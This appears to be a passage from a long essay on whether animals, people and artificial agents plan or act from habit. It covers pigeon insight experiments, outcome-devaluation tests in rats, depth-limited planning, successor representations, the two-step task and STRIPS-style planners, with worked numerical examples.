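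In the test, the pigeon saw the box and the banana together for the first time without the box under the banana. Each prompted the same behaviour as in training, so the bird wavered between them and looked puzzled. Stretching towards the banana brought no reward, so the bird did it less and began to push the box instead. It pushed the box towards the banana, as it had pushed it towards the green spot in training. This eventually put the box under the banana, the arrangement in which climbing and pecking had been rewarded, so the bird climbed onto the box and pecked the banana.

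The banana could replace the spot because both had brought grain, although they do not look alike. In *Bringing Cognition and Creativity into the Behavioral Laboratory*, Epstein (1986) described a child who pushes a chair to a table to reach a cookie jar. He supposed that the next day the child is more likely to do it again for a toy car than for a roll of toilet paper, although the roll looks more like the jar.

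Resurgence did not play a large part in that solution, but Epstein thought it was the main reason pigeons in another experiment used a box to extend their reach. Something like automatic chaining may also explain how birds pull up food on a string. *Animal Cognition* (2013) raises the possibility that they rely on immediate visual feedback, without mentally simulating the result.

These explanations are easy to give after the bird has finished. Epstein came to distrust his own because he had been dividing each performance into segments to fit his principles, applying one principle to the first ten seconds and another to the next minute. He therefore wrote extinction, reward, resurgence and automatic chaining as equations that apply to every behaviour at every moment, and ran them on a computer.

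Epstein's test case was a puzzle in which a person has to join two hanging strings that are too far apart to reach at once. In the simulation, pulling one string towards the other became steadily less likely. Tying an object to a string became more likely, which made swinging it more likely, and that made joining the strings more likely. People solve the puzzle the same way. But Epstein had given the program a short list of relevant behaviours and the figures describing the task. The simulation therefore shows that his principles can produce the right order, but leaves open how a person comes to consider tying something to the string.

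### An artificial pigeon

Hull had suggested that a machine built to obey his postulates would settle whether purely physical means could produce adaptive behaviour. Colin and Belpaeme (2019) tried something similar with a modern learning program in *Reinforcement Learning and Insight in the Artificial Pigeon*. They simulated the pigeon's chamber as a ten-by-ten grid in which the bird could walk, peck in four directions, and jump on or off the box.

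Their program was an *actor-critic* learner. The critic estimates how much reward is likely to follow from the present situation, and this estimate is a cached value. The actor chooses actions and becomes more likely to repeat one that leads somewhere better than the critic estimated. Neither works out in advance what a sequence of actions would lead to.

Colin and Belpaeme taught 20 artificial pigeons the two routines that the real pigeons had learned. A second group of 20 received the same training plus 150,000 more time steps of it, and a third group of 20 received no training. All 60 then faced the box-and-banana problem repeatedly, with the objects in new places each time.

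Both trained groups did far better than the untrained one. In the group with extra training, many agents failed for a while and then improved abruptly, and the critic's estimates rose at the same time. People who solve a puzzle by insight report a similar pattern, in which they get stuck and then suddenly feel close to the solution. A sudden solution after a period of failure is therefore poor evidence of search, because a learner that cannot search also produces it.

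The most important result of the original experiment was that the best real pigeons solved the problem at the first attempt, and few of the artificial ones did. The artificial birds also earned rewards during the test and learned from them, so the model reproduced fast learning over many attempts. The researchers suspect that the birds were slow to learn to treat the banana like the spot, and that the rest of the solution followed once they had, but they did not check this inside the networks. One possible remedy they list is a learner that tries out actions in a simulation before acting, which would be search.

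Shupe (2024), in *The irreconcilability of insight*, argues that researchers should stop asking whether animals have insight and test for means–end reasoning instead. Studies of people identify insight largely by the "aha" feeling, which an animal cannot report, while studies of animals define it by the absence of associative learning.

### Does the anticipatory reaction already represent the goal?

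Someone could object that Hull's account still includes goals under another name. He wrote that the anticipatory reaction was "the physical substance of goal or directive ideas", and later defined a goal as the rewarding state towards which such a reaction directs behaviour. The reaction occurs before the outcome, is part of the response to that outcome and helps to bring it about, and many philosophers would require little more to call it a representation.

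It also carries more information than a cached value. Hull used it to explain an experiment in which monkeys solved a problem expecting one kind of food, but Tinklepaugh had secretly replaced it with another. They tended to refuse the substitute, although they would otherwise have eaten it. An animal that had stored only the value of the place would have no reason to refuse food of about the same value.

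The reaction carries no information about which action leads where. It prompts each first step with whatever strength past rewards have given that step. In the five rooms, such an animal would still set off for A after seeing the food moved to C, because the anticipation of food had always gone with the move toward A. It would pass some tests of outcome devaluation, though. Hunger is one of the cues for each step, so an animal that has just eaten its fill should work less for food without predicting anything. Hull's animal therefore has something like a goal but does not search, so evidence of such a goal is not evidence of search.

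### Food, water and the order of training

The anticipatory reaction is specific to a particular reward, so the reward an animal was working for when it learned each routine should matter. Hull predicted that learning would transfer better between routes if the animal was hungry both times than if its needs differed. The pigeons in the last section fit this prediction, since those that had earned food for one routine and water for the other failed to combine them at first.

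In a master's thesis at Michigan State University, *A Gestalt Versus a Stimulus Response Analysis of Reasoning in the Rat*, Graziano (1956) tested the idea on 37 rats in a maze that Hull had designed on paper in 1935. Alleys led from the start to a white box, a grey box and a black box, and another alley joined the white box to the grey one. When hungry, the rats learned to run to the grey box for food, both from the start and from the white box. When thirsty, they learned to run from the start to the white and black boxes for water. In the test, the rats were hungry and the direct alley to the grey box was closed. To reach the food, they had to choose the white box over the black one, because only the white box led to the grey box.

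Hull's explanation of how a rat could do this depends on the order of training. If the rat learns about the food first, the white box already sets off the anticipatory food reaction when the rat later comes there to drink. Drinking strengthens the reaction, which spreads back along the alley to the start and later draws the hungry rat that way. If the rat learns about the water first, the white box has no food reaction to spread, and the rat should choose at random. On Maier's view the order should make no difference, because a rat that reasons can join the two experiences either way. The numbers of rats that chose the white box were:

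| Training | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food first, then water while also hungry on the early days | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Food first, then water while well fed | 7 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Water first, then food | 8 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

Graziano found a simpler explanation than reasoning for why the rats in the top row did best. During the first days of water training, these rats were hungry as well as thirsty, and they came to avoid the black box. When they were hungry again in the test, they avoided its alley and took the only other one open. The other two groups did not differ reliably, and both performed close to chance on the first test. Graziano rejected both Hull's account and Maier's.

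The result is less decisive than that, because a group of 12 is too small to reveal a modest preference. The rats also ate in the grey box after every test, so their later improvement may be ordinary learning. The maze had high walls, while Maier's rats ran on open paths with a view of the room. Still, a rat with a usable map should have known where the white box led, regardless of what it had drunk there. Graziano also cites a study of preschool children by Kendler and Kendler, in which the order of training that should work better under Hull's account did not lead to more correct inferences.

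### Mistakes that a planner would avoid

Hull listed twenty predictions, and the most useful ones concern errors. A rat that has learned where the food is should prefer dead ends that point towards it, because in open space each would be the start of a short route there. As training goes on, the rat should enter these dead ends more often for a time, then turn back earlier and earlier until it no longer enters them. Even then, a slight disturbance just before the turning, such as a soft buzzer, should send it into the dead end again.

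Experiments had already confirmed the preference for dead ends that point at the food. That preference alone is not evidence against planning, since heading towards the food is a sensible guess for an animal with an incomplete map. The relapse is a better test, because a buzzer gives a rat no reason to enter an alley that its map shows is a dead end, but it could bring back a habit that failure had suppressed. Hull acknowledged that many of his twenty predictions were still untested.

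The pigeons made the kinds of errors expected from chaining. Epstein's bird, which had learned four routines, climbed onto its box after pushing it only halfway to the banana, and Cook and Fowler's birds pushed a box that they could not have stood on.

New Caledonian crows are a harder case. In *New Caledonian Crows Can Interconnect Behaviors Learned in Different Contexts* (Neves Filho, Knaus and Taylor, 2019), six crows had to open a cloth door, fly into the next cage, take a stone from a box, carry it back and drop it into a device that released food. They had learned parts of this months apart, in different settings and for different rewards, though never for water. One crow succeeded in the first test, after about five and a half minutes, and three more succeeded after they had practised searching for stones. The two that had never learned to open the door to get into another cage never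 succeeded.

The experimenters then moved the stones and the device so that the crows had to perform the same actions in a different order. Three of the four successful crows solved both new versions. Neves Filho and colleagues conclude that this was not classic chaining, in which an animal learns each link in a fixed order. But Epstein's automatic chaining has no fixed order. A crow with a stone in its beak may head for the device wherever it is, and the birds could see from one cage into the other.

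The crows' mistakes suggest the same thing. An empty box stood next to the box of stones, and although both were transparent, every crow opened the empty one the first time it solved the task. In the rearranged versions, only one of the three successful crows still did so. The other two may have begun to look ahead, or may have learned by then that opening the empty box got them nothing.

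## Is there a line between habit and planning, or a scale?

For more than forty years, psychologists have tested whether animals look ahead by changing what a reward is worth, or whether an action still earns it. They then see whether the animal behaves differently before it has had a chance to learn from the results. They use this test because more puzzles like the crows' would not show whether an animal was looking ahead.

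### Making the reward worthless

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the usual form of outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a left lever for pellets of one flavour and a right lever for pellets of another. The experimenter then spoils one flavour away from the levers, for example by making the rat ill after it eats those pellets. Finally the rat gets the levers back, but neither delivers any food. If the rat presses a lever to get its pellets, it should now prefer the lever for the unspoiled flavour. If it presses because pressing was rewarded in the past, it should treat the two levers alike, since nothing has happened at either one to change that history.

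The levers must deliver no pellets during the test because a rat that received the spoiled pellets again could learn from experience to stop pressing. There must be two levers because illness might make a rat press less in general but would not make it prefer one lever to the other.

A companion test keeps the reward's value the same but changes the link between action and reward. Dolan and Dayan describe a rat that has learned to press a lever for food and then receives food just as often when it does not press. If the rat knows what pressing achieves, it should press less.

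They also describe rats that learned to press a lever while thirsty, some for water and others for a salt solution. When experimenters later deprived both groups of salt, the rats that had worked for the solution pressed more, even though the lever now gave nothing. These rats had learned what the lever delivered, and not only a cached value for pressing it, before they had any particular use for salt.

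Rats usually pass the devaluation test after a little training and fail it after a lot, especially if they have had only one action to perform and one reward to earn. *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003) reports that damage to the prelimbic area, part of the frontal cortex, made rats insensitive to reward value even after short training. According to Dolan and Dayan, rats with damage to the neighbouring infralimbic area still respond to the change in value after long training. Two regions of the striatum, deeper in the brain, show a similar contrast.

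These lesions are the best evidence for a line between habit and planning. If habit were just planning done badly, it would be odd for brain damage to make a well-trained rat more responsive to the value of its food. Someone who prefers a scale could reply that one region makes planning deeper and the other cuts it short, but those would still be two mechanisms that an experimenter can disable separately.

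The shift from goal-directed to habitual control is less reliable in people than in rats. Dolan and Dayan describe one experiment in which people with little training responded to devaluation and people with extensive training did not, as in rats. However, in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) cite five later failed attempts by de Wit and colleagues to create habits in healthy people through long training.

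### A belief and a desire

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned the two tests into a rule for deciding when an animal acts for a goal. *GOALIATH*, a later theory of goal-directed behaviour, sums up their criteria. An action meets the *belief criterion* if the agent shows that it knows how the action relates to the outcome, and the *desire criterion* if it shows that it wants the outcome. Making the action irrelevant to the reward tests the belief, and devaluation tests the desire, although the rat also needs the belief to know which lever to avoid.

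Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, give an example of an action that looks purposeful and fails. A pigeon has learned that a small light comes before food, and it pecks at the light. The experimenters then change the rule so that any peck at the light cancels the food. The light stops being a signal for food, and the pecking dies away. Once the bird leaves the light alone, food follows it again, so the light becomes a signal again and the bird goes back to pecking. One pigeon went through two full cycles in 40 trials.

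The critics Allen and Bekoff had suggested that animals in such experiments might still get food often enough to keep believing that approaching food works. Heyes and Dickinson answered that the timing doesn't fit this explanation, because the pigeon resumes pecking after a run of trials in which it got food by *not* pecking. A belief about the effect of pecking therefore could not explain why the pecking resumes.

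The criteria can also give a false negative. An experimenter who makes hungry rats thirsty might expect them to work harder for sugar water, and conclude that they are acting out of habit if they don't. But Dickinson and Dawson found that rats adjust to such a change only if they have drunk the sugar water while thirsty before, and so learned that it relieves thirst. Heyes and Dickinson accept that a failed test may mean only that the experimenter changed the wrong thing.

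They also explain why watching an animal in its usual surroundings is not enough. Evolution can fit an automatic reaction so well to those surroundings that it looks rational until an experimenter makes the world behave in an unusual way. Learning can do the same. In the five rooms, the cached-value agent got round the locked door without any belief about where the food was, and moving the food exposed this.

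Even in the classic experiment, a rat's lever pressing does not fit wholly under habit or planning. *minor action puzzle*, a set of lecture slides on Dickinson's work, notes that his rats pressed less after the food was devalued but did not stop. If the pressing was a habit, devaluation should not have reduced it, and if the rats were pressing for the food, they should have stopped. The slides resolve this by applying the distinction to the processes that produce an action, both of which can contribute to the same lever press, instead of to the action itself. The mechanisms could then be sharply distinct even though the behaviour varies along a scale.

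### The numbers in the five rooms

The five-room example shows how the two processes can also work within a single decision. Suppose that the cached-value agent treats food one move away as worth 0.9 of the same food here. It gives each move it has learned a number, which is 0.9 times the number of the room the move leads to. A room then counts for as much as the best move out of it. With food in G, this gives:

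```
G = 1
A = 0.9 × G = 0.9
S = 0.9 × A = 0.81
B = 0.9 × A = 0.81
C = 0.9 × B = 0.729
```

The agent has never passed through B on its way to food. B has a value of 0.81 only because the agent once practised the move B→A after A had gained its own value. If it had practised B→A before ever eating in G, A's value would still have been 0, and so would B's, since 0.9 × 0 = 0. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains that cached values change only through direct experience, so B would stay at 0 until the agent made the move again.

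In this floor plan the agent would get round the locked door anyway, because B is the only other way out of S. But if S also opened onto an empty cupboard, an agent trained in the wrong order would have no reason to choose B over the cupboard. Its ability to recombine what it had learned would depend on the order of its training, as it did for the rats in Hull's theory.

An agent could avoid this problem by rehearsing. Dolan and Dayan describe cells in the rat hippocampus that each normally fire when the rat is in one particular place. While the rat rests or sleeps, these cells fire in sequences that trace familiar routes forwards or backwards. Some researchers think the brain uses these replays to update its cached values, and a family of learning programs called DYNA works in this way. If our agent replayed B→A after eating in G, B's value would rise to 0.81 without another visit. Its later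 choice would still be a simple look-up, but the value it looked up would depend partly on a memory of how the rooms connect.

In Test 2, where the food is in C, an agent that looks one move ahead from S finds no food in either neighbouring room and has to fall back on their old cached values:

```
Go to A: 0.9
Go to B: 0.81
```

It goes to A, which is the wrong way. Suppose instead that it has a map and follows each path for two moves before falling back on the cached values. By way of B it reaches C, where it knows there is food worth 1. By way of A it can reach G, which it knows is empty, or S or B, each with a cached value of 0.81:

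```
Go to B: 0.9 × 1    = 0.9
Go to A: 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729
```

It goes to B and then to the food. The two agents have the same cached values and choose by the same rule. The only difference is that one looks a move further ahead before using those values.

### Planning part of the way

Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, proposed that people decide like this, and called the method *plan-until-habit*. A person imagines the first *k* steps of a course of action, adds up the rewards expected along the way, and then adds the cached value of whatever comes next. For three steps, the formula is:

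value = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³ × cached value

Here r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards expected at each step and γ is the discount, which was 0.9 in the five rooms. The sums above leave out the discount on the first move because it is the same for every choice. The formula describes pure habit when *k* is 0 and pure planning when *k* is large enough to reach the end of the task. A larger *k* usually gives a more accurate answer but takes longer.

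Earlier experiments could not detect anything between habit and planning because their tasks were too short. Keramati and colleagues designed a three-stage task and gave it to 30 students in London. A student chose between two abstract pictures, and each choice led 70 per cent of the time to one pair of new pictures and otherwise to another pair. A second choice led, with the same odds, to one of four final pictures. Only one of the four held a point, which stayed in place for about five trials on average and then moved to another picture.

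The test was whether a student who had just won a point would make the same first choice again. That depends on how far ahead the student plans and on whether the last trial had taken the usual or the rare turn at each stage:

| Turns taken on the winning trial | Plans both steps | Plans one step, then uses cached values | Habit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, then usual | Repeats | Repeats | Repeats |
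| Usual, then rare | Switches | Repeats | Repeats |
| Rare, then usual | Switches | Switches | Repeats |
| Rare, then rare | Repeats | Switches | Repeats |

Someone acting from habit repeats whatever was followed by a win. Someone who plans both steps aims for the final picture that held the point and picks the first choice most likely to lead there. If both steps took a rare turn, the two cancel out and the original choice is still the best one. Someone who plans a single step aims for the middle pair of pictures that came before the win and ignores what happened between that pair and the win.

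Half the students had two seconds for each choice and the other half had 0.7 seconds. A mixture of full and one-step planning, with no pure habit at the first stage, best fitted both groups' choices. Full planning was stronger in the group with more time. One-step planning was stronger in the hurried group, but only after a win. Students who relied more on one-step planning at the first stage also relied more on pure habit at the second, where only one step remained.

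These choices depended on cached values. A person who imagined one step ahead without using them would have found no points there and had no reason to prefer either picture. Keramati and colleagues conclude that habit and planning are two ends of a spectrum, and that earlier tasks made them look like separate systems by allowing nothing in between.

The experiment provides only limited evidence for a smooth scale. The task allowed only three planning depths, and a blend of two of them best described each group. The same blend could come from people who always plan to a middling depth or from people who plan fully on some trials and partly on others. The experiment does establish that a cached value can serve as the last term in a plan, so evidence of habit in a choice does not rule out planning in the same choice.

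Looking further ahead also doesn't remove every difference between the agents in the five rooms. In Test 3, where locked doors cut off the food and the searcher stays put, an agent that looks two moves ahead still sets out, because each path it imagines ends in a room with a good cached value. Looking ten moves ahead lowers the estimated value of the first move to 0.9⁹ × 0.81, or about 0.31, but this is still above zero, so the agent still sets out. Unlike the searcher, an agent that relies on a cached value at the end of its plan can't work out that G is out of reach, however far ahead it looks.

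### Planning the way to a habitual goal

Habit can also come first in a decision and planning second. Cushman and Morris (2015) note in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* that research had mostly treated habits and plans as competitors for control of behaviour. In their alternative, as Keramati and colleagues summarise it, people plan how to reach a goal, but reward strengthens the tendency to pick that goal again, just as it strengthens an ordinary habit.

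A commuter might drive to her usual supermarket on a day when another shop has what she needs. If the road is closed, she studies the map and finds a way round. She is then planning a route to a destination she chose out of habit.

An agent like this in the five rooms would always set out for G, because it has eaten there before, and would use its map to get there. With the direct door locked, it would plan S→B→A→G. With both doors into A locked, it would find that G is out of reach and stay put. It would pass both of these tests, but if the food were moved to C, it would fail by walking to the empty G, like the agent that cannot plan. So even proof that an agent searched for its detour would not show that it chose its goal based on the outcome's current value.

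Keramati and colleagues argue that this model does not fit their results. Under the model, a student who had just won would aim for the same picture again and make the same first choice to reach it, whether or not the last trial had taken a rare turn. But the students' choices did depend on the rare turns. This counts against habitual goals as a full account of that task, in which the point moved every few trials and a fixed goal was little use. It is weaker evidence about settings where the same goal stays worthwhile for months.

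### A stored map of where things lead

Another kind of agent stores something richer than a value but does less work than a search. For each place, it records how often it can expect to be in every other place later on, with distant visits counting for less. This record is the *successor representation*, which lay behind the earlier remark that rats and people navigate as if they had stored which places tend to follow which. To get the value of a place, the agent multiplies each expected number of visits by the reward it now believes is there, and adds up the results:

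V(x) = Σ M(x, y) × r(y)

V(x) is the value of place x, M(x, y) is the expected discounted number of visits to y when starting from x, and r(y) is the reward at y. Russek and colleagues note that an agent can learn values from a record like M with the same simple method it would use to learn ordinary cached values. *Reward Bases* explains that keeping M separate from r is useful because an agent that has already stored M can work out all the new values at once if the rewards change.

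Suppose an agent has wandered through the five rooms, choosing doors at random, and has stored how often it can expect to visit each room. With a discount of 0.9 and food in G, room A is worth 1.08 and room B is worth 0.79. (Values can exceed 1 because the agent keeps returning to the food.) When the agent sees the food move to C, it changes two entries in its list of rewards. B is now worth 1.08 and A is worth 0.79, so the agent heads for B and finds the food. It passes the test that the cached-value agent failed, and it does so without simulating any paths.

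If the food is back in G and the far doors are swapped, so that A opens onto C and B opens onto G, the right move from S is again to B. But the agent's record still shows many visits to G from A, so the agent will go to A even if it has seen the doors swapped. It can change the record only by walking through the rooms again.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task that makes the same comparison in people. Participants first see two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with either the two rewards swapped or the two final pictures swapped, each keeping its reward. Participants then say which of the two first pictures they would rather start from. In both versions the better starting picture has changed, and participants have to infer this because they have not seen the first pictures since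 the swap. A full planner would find the two versions equally easy.

Momennejad and colleagues (2017) found that people adjusted better when the rewards had changed than when the sequence had changed. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites this as showing that people have the weakness expected of the successor representation, and quotes the researchers' phrase for it, a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". On this view, the habit is in what a person expects to happen next, and the person can still respond immediately to new information about rewards.

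The stored record also depends on how the agent behaved while learning it. If our agent had recorded only what happens when it heads for food in G, its record for B would contain A and G but no visits to C. After the food moved to C, both A and B would be worth 0, so the agent would have no reason to go either way. It would no longer be drawn to G, but it would not know how to reach C.

Here are the agents side by side on the three tests from the first section:

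| Agent | Test 1: S–A locked, food at G | Test 2: all doors open, food at C | Test 3: S–A and B–A locked, food at G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values only | Eats | Goes to the empty G | Shuttles between S and B |
| Looks two moves ahead, then uses cached values | Eats | Eats | Keeps moving and never reaches A |
| Habitual goal, planned route | Eats | Goes to the empty G | Does not set out |
| Successor representation, learned by wandering | Eats | Eats | Shuttles between S and B |
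| Full search | Eats | Eats | Does not set out |

All five agents get round the locked door in Test 1. Pure caching and full search are at opposite ends of a scale, but the agents between them do not fall into a single order. The agent with a habitual goal copes with Test 3 and fails Test 2, while the agent with the successor representation does the reverse, so neither is more flexible overall. An agent can be flexible about what is worth having, how places connect, or how far ahead it looks, and it can have any one of these kinds of flexibility without the others. We therefore have to specify which change an agent must cope with before we can say how flexible it is.

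### Habits that look like plans

All this assumes that experimenters can tell from behaviour which kind of agent they are studying. For about fifteen years, many researchers who study people have relied on the two-step task, which is similar to the task Keramati and colleagues used but shorter. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes the design. A participant chooses between two options, each of which leads to its own second stage 70 per cent of the time and to the other option's second stage the rest of the time. At the second stage the participant chooses again and may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly, so there is always something to learn.

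The informative trials are those on which someone takes a rare turn and wins. Say that option A usually leads to stage a and option B to stage b, and that both stages have a value of 0.5. The participant picks A, lands in b by the rare turn and wins, which raises the value of b to 0.75. A planner weighs each stage by how likely each option is to lead there:

```
Option A: 0.7 × 0.5  + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575
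Option B: 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5  = 0.675
```

The planner switches to B, because B is more likely to lead back to where the win happened. A simple habit learner raises the value of A, the option it chose, and picks A again. Dolan and Dayan report that people do some of both, and the balance varies widely between people.

Akam and colleagues used simulations to show how this test can go wrong. Planning has almost no advantage in the original task, where their simulated planner was rewarded on 55.7 per cent of trials and their habit learner on 55.8 per cent. Animals tend not to use a complicated strategy that brings no extra reward, so researchers who use the task with animals have to make planning more rewarding. Akam and colleagues simulated a version in which the first choice led to its usual second stage 80 per cent of the time, and one second stage gave rewards far more often than the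 other until the two swapped roles. The planner was then rewarded on 64.9 per cent of trials and the habit learner on 59.4 per cent.

In this version, however, the habit learner also seemed to plan. It chose correctly more often when it already had a strong preference, and a correct choice was more likely to be followed by the usual turn and a win. Trials with the usual turn and a win therefore tended to begin with a strong preference. Because that preference carried over to the next trial, the learner repeated its choice more often after these trials, even though it did not use information about the turns. Researchers can correct for this by including in their analysis whether each choice was correct.

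Agents that learn a better habit pose a harder problem. One simulated agent used its last win or loss, and the place where it happened, as a signal. It learned four fixed responses: after a win in a, choose A; after a win in b, choose B; after a loss in a, choose B; and after a loss in b, choose A. With these responses, it switched after a rare turn and a win, exactly as a planner would, but it never considered where A or B would take it.

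That agent is easy to identify because only the most recent trial affects its choice. Another simulated agent kept a running estimate of which second stage was currently the good one, and had a fixed response to each estimate. It won about as often as the planner, and its choices looked almost the same. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting models to their simulated data, but they had 100,000 trials for each agent, while a typical human experiment has about 200 per person.

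This doesn't overturn most of the findings in people. An agent would need long experience to learn such responses, while participants usually have a short session and hear in advance how the task works. The concern is greater for heavily trained animals and for people who have had much extra practice, whose apparently planned choices no longer get worse when they do a second demanding task at the same time. These people may have replaced planning with a set of good responses.

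Akam and colleagues give the example of someone who has driven to work for years and may no longer plan the trip, but only notice whether it is rush hour and take the route that works best at that time. A fallback for each common type of block could form in the same way. The driver's response would then depend on what was blocked and would get her to work without her comparing any routes that morning.

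One remedy is to change the connections as well as the rewards, so that option A occasionally starts leading mostly to stage b. A fixed response to the place of the last win then stops working, while a planner only has to update its map. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* used a task with such reversals for this reason. Another remedy is to look for signs of the planning itself. Dolan and Dayan report that when a rat hesitates at a fork in a maze, its place cells can fire in a sequence that represents positions ahead of it along the possible paths, and that this activity is related to the path it then takes.

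Akam and colleagues see the successor representation and the better habits as reasons to think of a spectrum instead of two classes. They still think it is worth asking whether an agent, when it chooses, predicts the situation its action will lead to. Each of their simulated agents either does this or doesn't. But the agent with the running estimate and the planner differ in this respect and still behave almost identically, so a line between mechanisms may be real but very hard to detect from behaviour.

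### Devaluation for a language-model agent

In November 2026 Schulz and Scheuber proposed running the devaluation test on a language-model agent to study compulsive behaviour, in which people repeat an action despite its unwanted results. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder are more likely than others to keep responding for a reward after hearing that it has become worthless. Either their habits are too strong, or they don't understand well enough which action earns which reward. Schulz and Scheuber suggest that testing an artificial agent could show which of these faults is enough to produce the pattern.

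In their design, the agent earns rewards by responding to cues. One copy gets brief training and an identical copy gets long training. The experimenters then devalue one reward, either by telling the agent that it is worthless or by setting it to zero in a separate phase without saying so. In the final test the agent gets no feedback, like the rat with the empty levers. If strong habits explain why an agent keeps responding after devaluation, only the copy with long training should do so, and it should still correctly report what each response earns. If weak knowledge is the cause, both copies should keep responding and both should do badly when asked to report this.

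Unlike a rat, a language model might reproduce the pattern of a habit without having formed one, because its training text includes descriptions of people who practise something for a long time and then cannot stop. Schulz and Scheuber therefore add a comparison copy of the model, which reads a description of the training but does not go through it. If this copy behaves like the trained one, the result could come from reading alone. They would also have models from other developers predict the results, and would give little weight to any result those models could predict. Silently devaluing the reward may also not be equivalent to telling the agent that the reward is worthless. An agent that stops after being told may only be following the hint, so the silent version is closer to the experiment with rats.

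Even then, Schulz and Scheuber expect behaviour alone to settle little, since an agent can solve such a simple task in many ways. Their main test is to switch off the pathway inside the agent that links a cue directly to a response, and see whether the agent becomes sensitive to the reward's value again. To do this, researchers must be able to tell apart the parts of the agent that produce habits and the parts that produce goal-directed choices, and Schulz and Scheuber say that current models rarely allow this. They had not run the experiment when they published the proposal.

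## Is planning anything more than recombining known steps?

A traveller planning a journey from a railway timetable can only put existing connections in a new order, much as the pigeons did with pushing, climbing and pecking. Someone could therefore object that planning is just recombination, and that experimenters have been looking for a distinction between the two that does not exist. Planning programs are a good way to test this objection, because their programmers have to write down every step the program can use.

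### The pigeon's problem as a planning problem

In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed a planning program called STRIPS at SRI International. It used search to work out how a robot could move objects around a maze of rooms, according to an essay quoted in Dr. Dobb's. Most later planning languages describe actions the way STRIPS did. *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* (Nebel and Koehler, 1995) sets out a simple version. A *state* is the set of facts true at one moment. An *operator* is an action with a list of preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. A plan is a sequence of operators that leads from the initial state to one in which the goal is true.

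The box-and-banana problem fits this form. The bird starts on the floor with the box away from the banana, and the goal is "banana pecked".

| Operator | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | bird on floor, box away | box under banana | box away |
| Climb | bird on floor | bird on box | bird on floor |
| Peck | bird on box, box under banana | banana pecked | nothing |

To predict what an operator would do, the planner checks the preconditions and then updates the list of facts:

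new state = (old state ∪ added facts) − deleted facts

At the start, Push and Climb are possible. Climb would leave the bird on a box in the wrong place, where none of the three operators applies, so the planner rejects Climb as the first step. Push would put the box under the banana, Climb would then put the bird on the box, and Peck would achieve the goal. This is the only one of the six possible orders that works.

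All three steps were on the list before the planner started, so a bird that carried out this plan for the first time would be recombining known steps. The objection is right to that extent.

### How the steps get chosen

Suppose we erase the last two columns of the table. The agent still knows when each action is possible, but not what that action would lead to. It can still produce the planner's sequence through Epstein's automatic chaining, in which each change in the scene prompts the next action.

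At the start, though, the scene allows both pushing and climbing, and a chaining agent does whichever the scene prompts more strongly. If it climbs first, it ends up on a box in the wrong place, as Epstein's four-routine pigeon did twice. The planner avoids this mistake because it has predicted where that would lead.

The two agents also respond differently when the goal changes. If the goal is just "bird on box", the planner climbs at once and leaves the banana alone. If the goal is "box under banana", it pushes the box there and stops. The chaining agent behaves as before in both cases, unless the goal is itself one of its cues. A planner is therefore an agent that selects its steps by their predicted results. We cannot identify one by whether its steps, or even their order, are new.

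### When a plan becomes a routine

A planner can also store a sequence that worked as a single new operator, called a *macro-operator*. The macro-operator for the banana problem requires the bird to be on the floor and the box to be away from the banana. It adds "box under banana", "bird on box" and "banana pecked", and deletes the two starting facts. The next time the bird is in this situation, the planner can solve the problem in one step.

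Storing a macro-operator saves work on familiar problems and adds work on others. A planner with three operators that blindly checked every three-step sequence would have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to consider. With the macro-operator as a fourth option, it finds the answer to a familiar problem among four single steps. But if the next problem needs three separate steps, it has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 sequences to check.

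A macro-operator is a routine in the sense used so far, so the same behaviour can be a plan at first and a routine later. A macro-operator also doesn't record the states between its steps. If the box jams halfway, a planner that still has the three original operators can work out what to do from there, but one that has kept only the macro-operator can only run it again.

### A table for every situation

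The opposite reduction is that planning is only storage. Someone could run a planner in advance on every situation an agent might meet, record the first move for each, and give the list to an agent that can only look things up. The giant tic-tac-toe table in the first section is an example.

The philosopher Ned Block used a table of this kind in 1981 to argue that behaviour alone does not make something intelligent. Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible typed conversation of a certain length. Their machine answers each remark by finding a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and giving its next line. It would converse like a person, but Block held that the only intelligence was the programmers'.

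Marcel Schoppers proposed building such tables, which he called *universal plans*, so that a robot in an unpredictable place would already have a response to anything that might happen, such as a baby knocking over its blocks. In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to actions the agent can carry out immediately. He objected that the table would usually be far too large.

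In a building with 20 doors, each either open or locked, a table needs an entry for every pattern of open and locked doors, and each extra door doubles the number of patterns. A searcher needs one fact per door (which rooms it joins and whether it is open) and a procedure for finding a path.

| Doors | Patterns the table must cover | Facts the searcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 |
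| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 30 |

Compression might still fit the table into a small device. To rule this out, Ginsberg compared the number of possible plans with the number of possible circuits. With *n* two-way sensors and a single decision, whether to act, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ plans. Each gate in a circuit of *g* gates can be one of 16 types and can take each input from any gate or sensor, so there are at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1) circuits. For 20 doors and 30,000 gates, that is at most about 2^1,012,000 circuits for 2^1,048,576 plans. Almost all the plans therefore need more than 30,000 gates, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of doors.

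### What the count can establish

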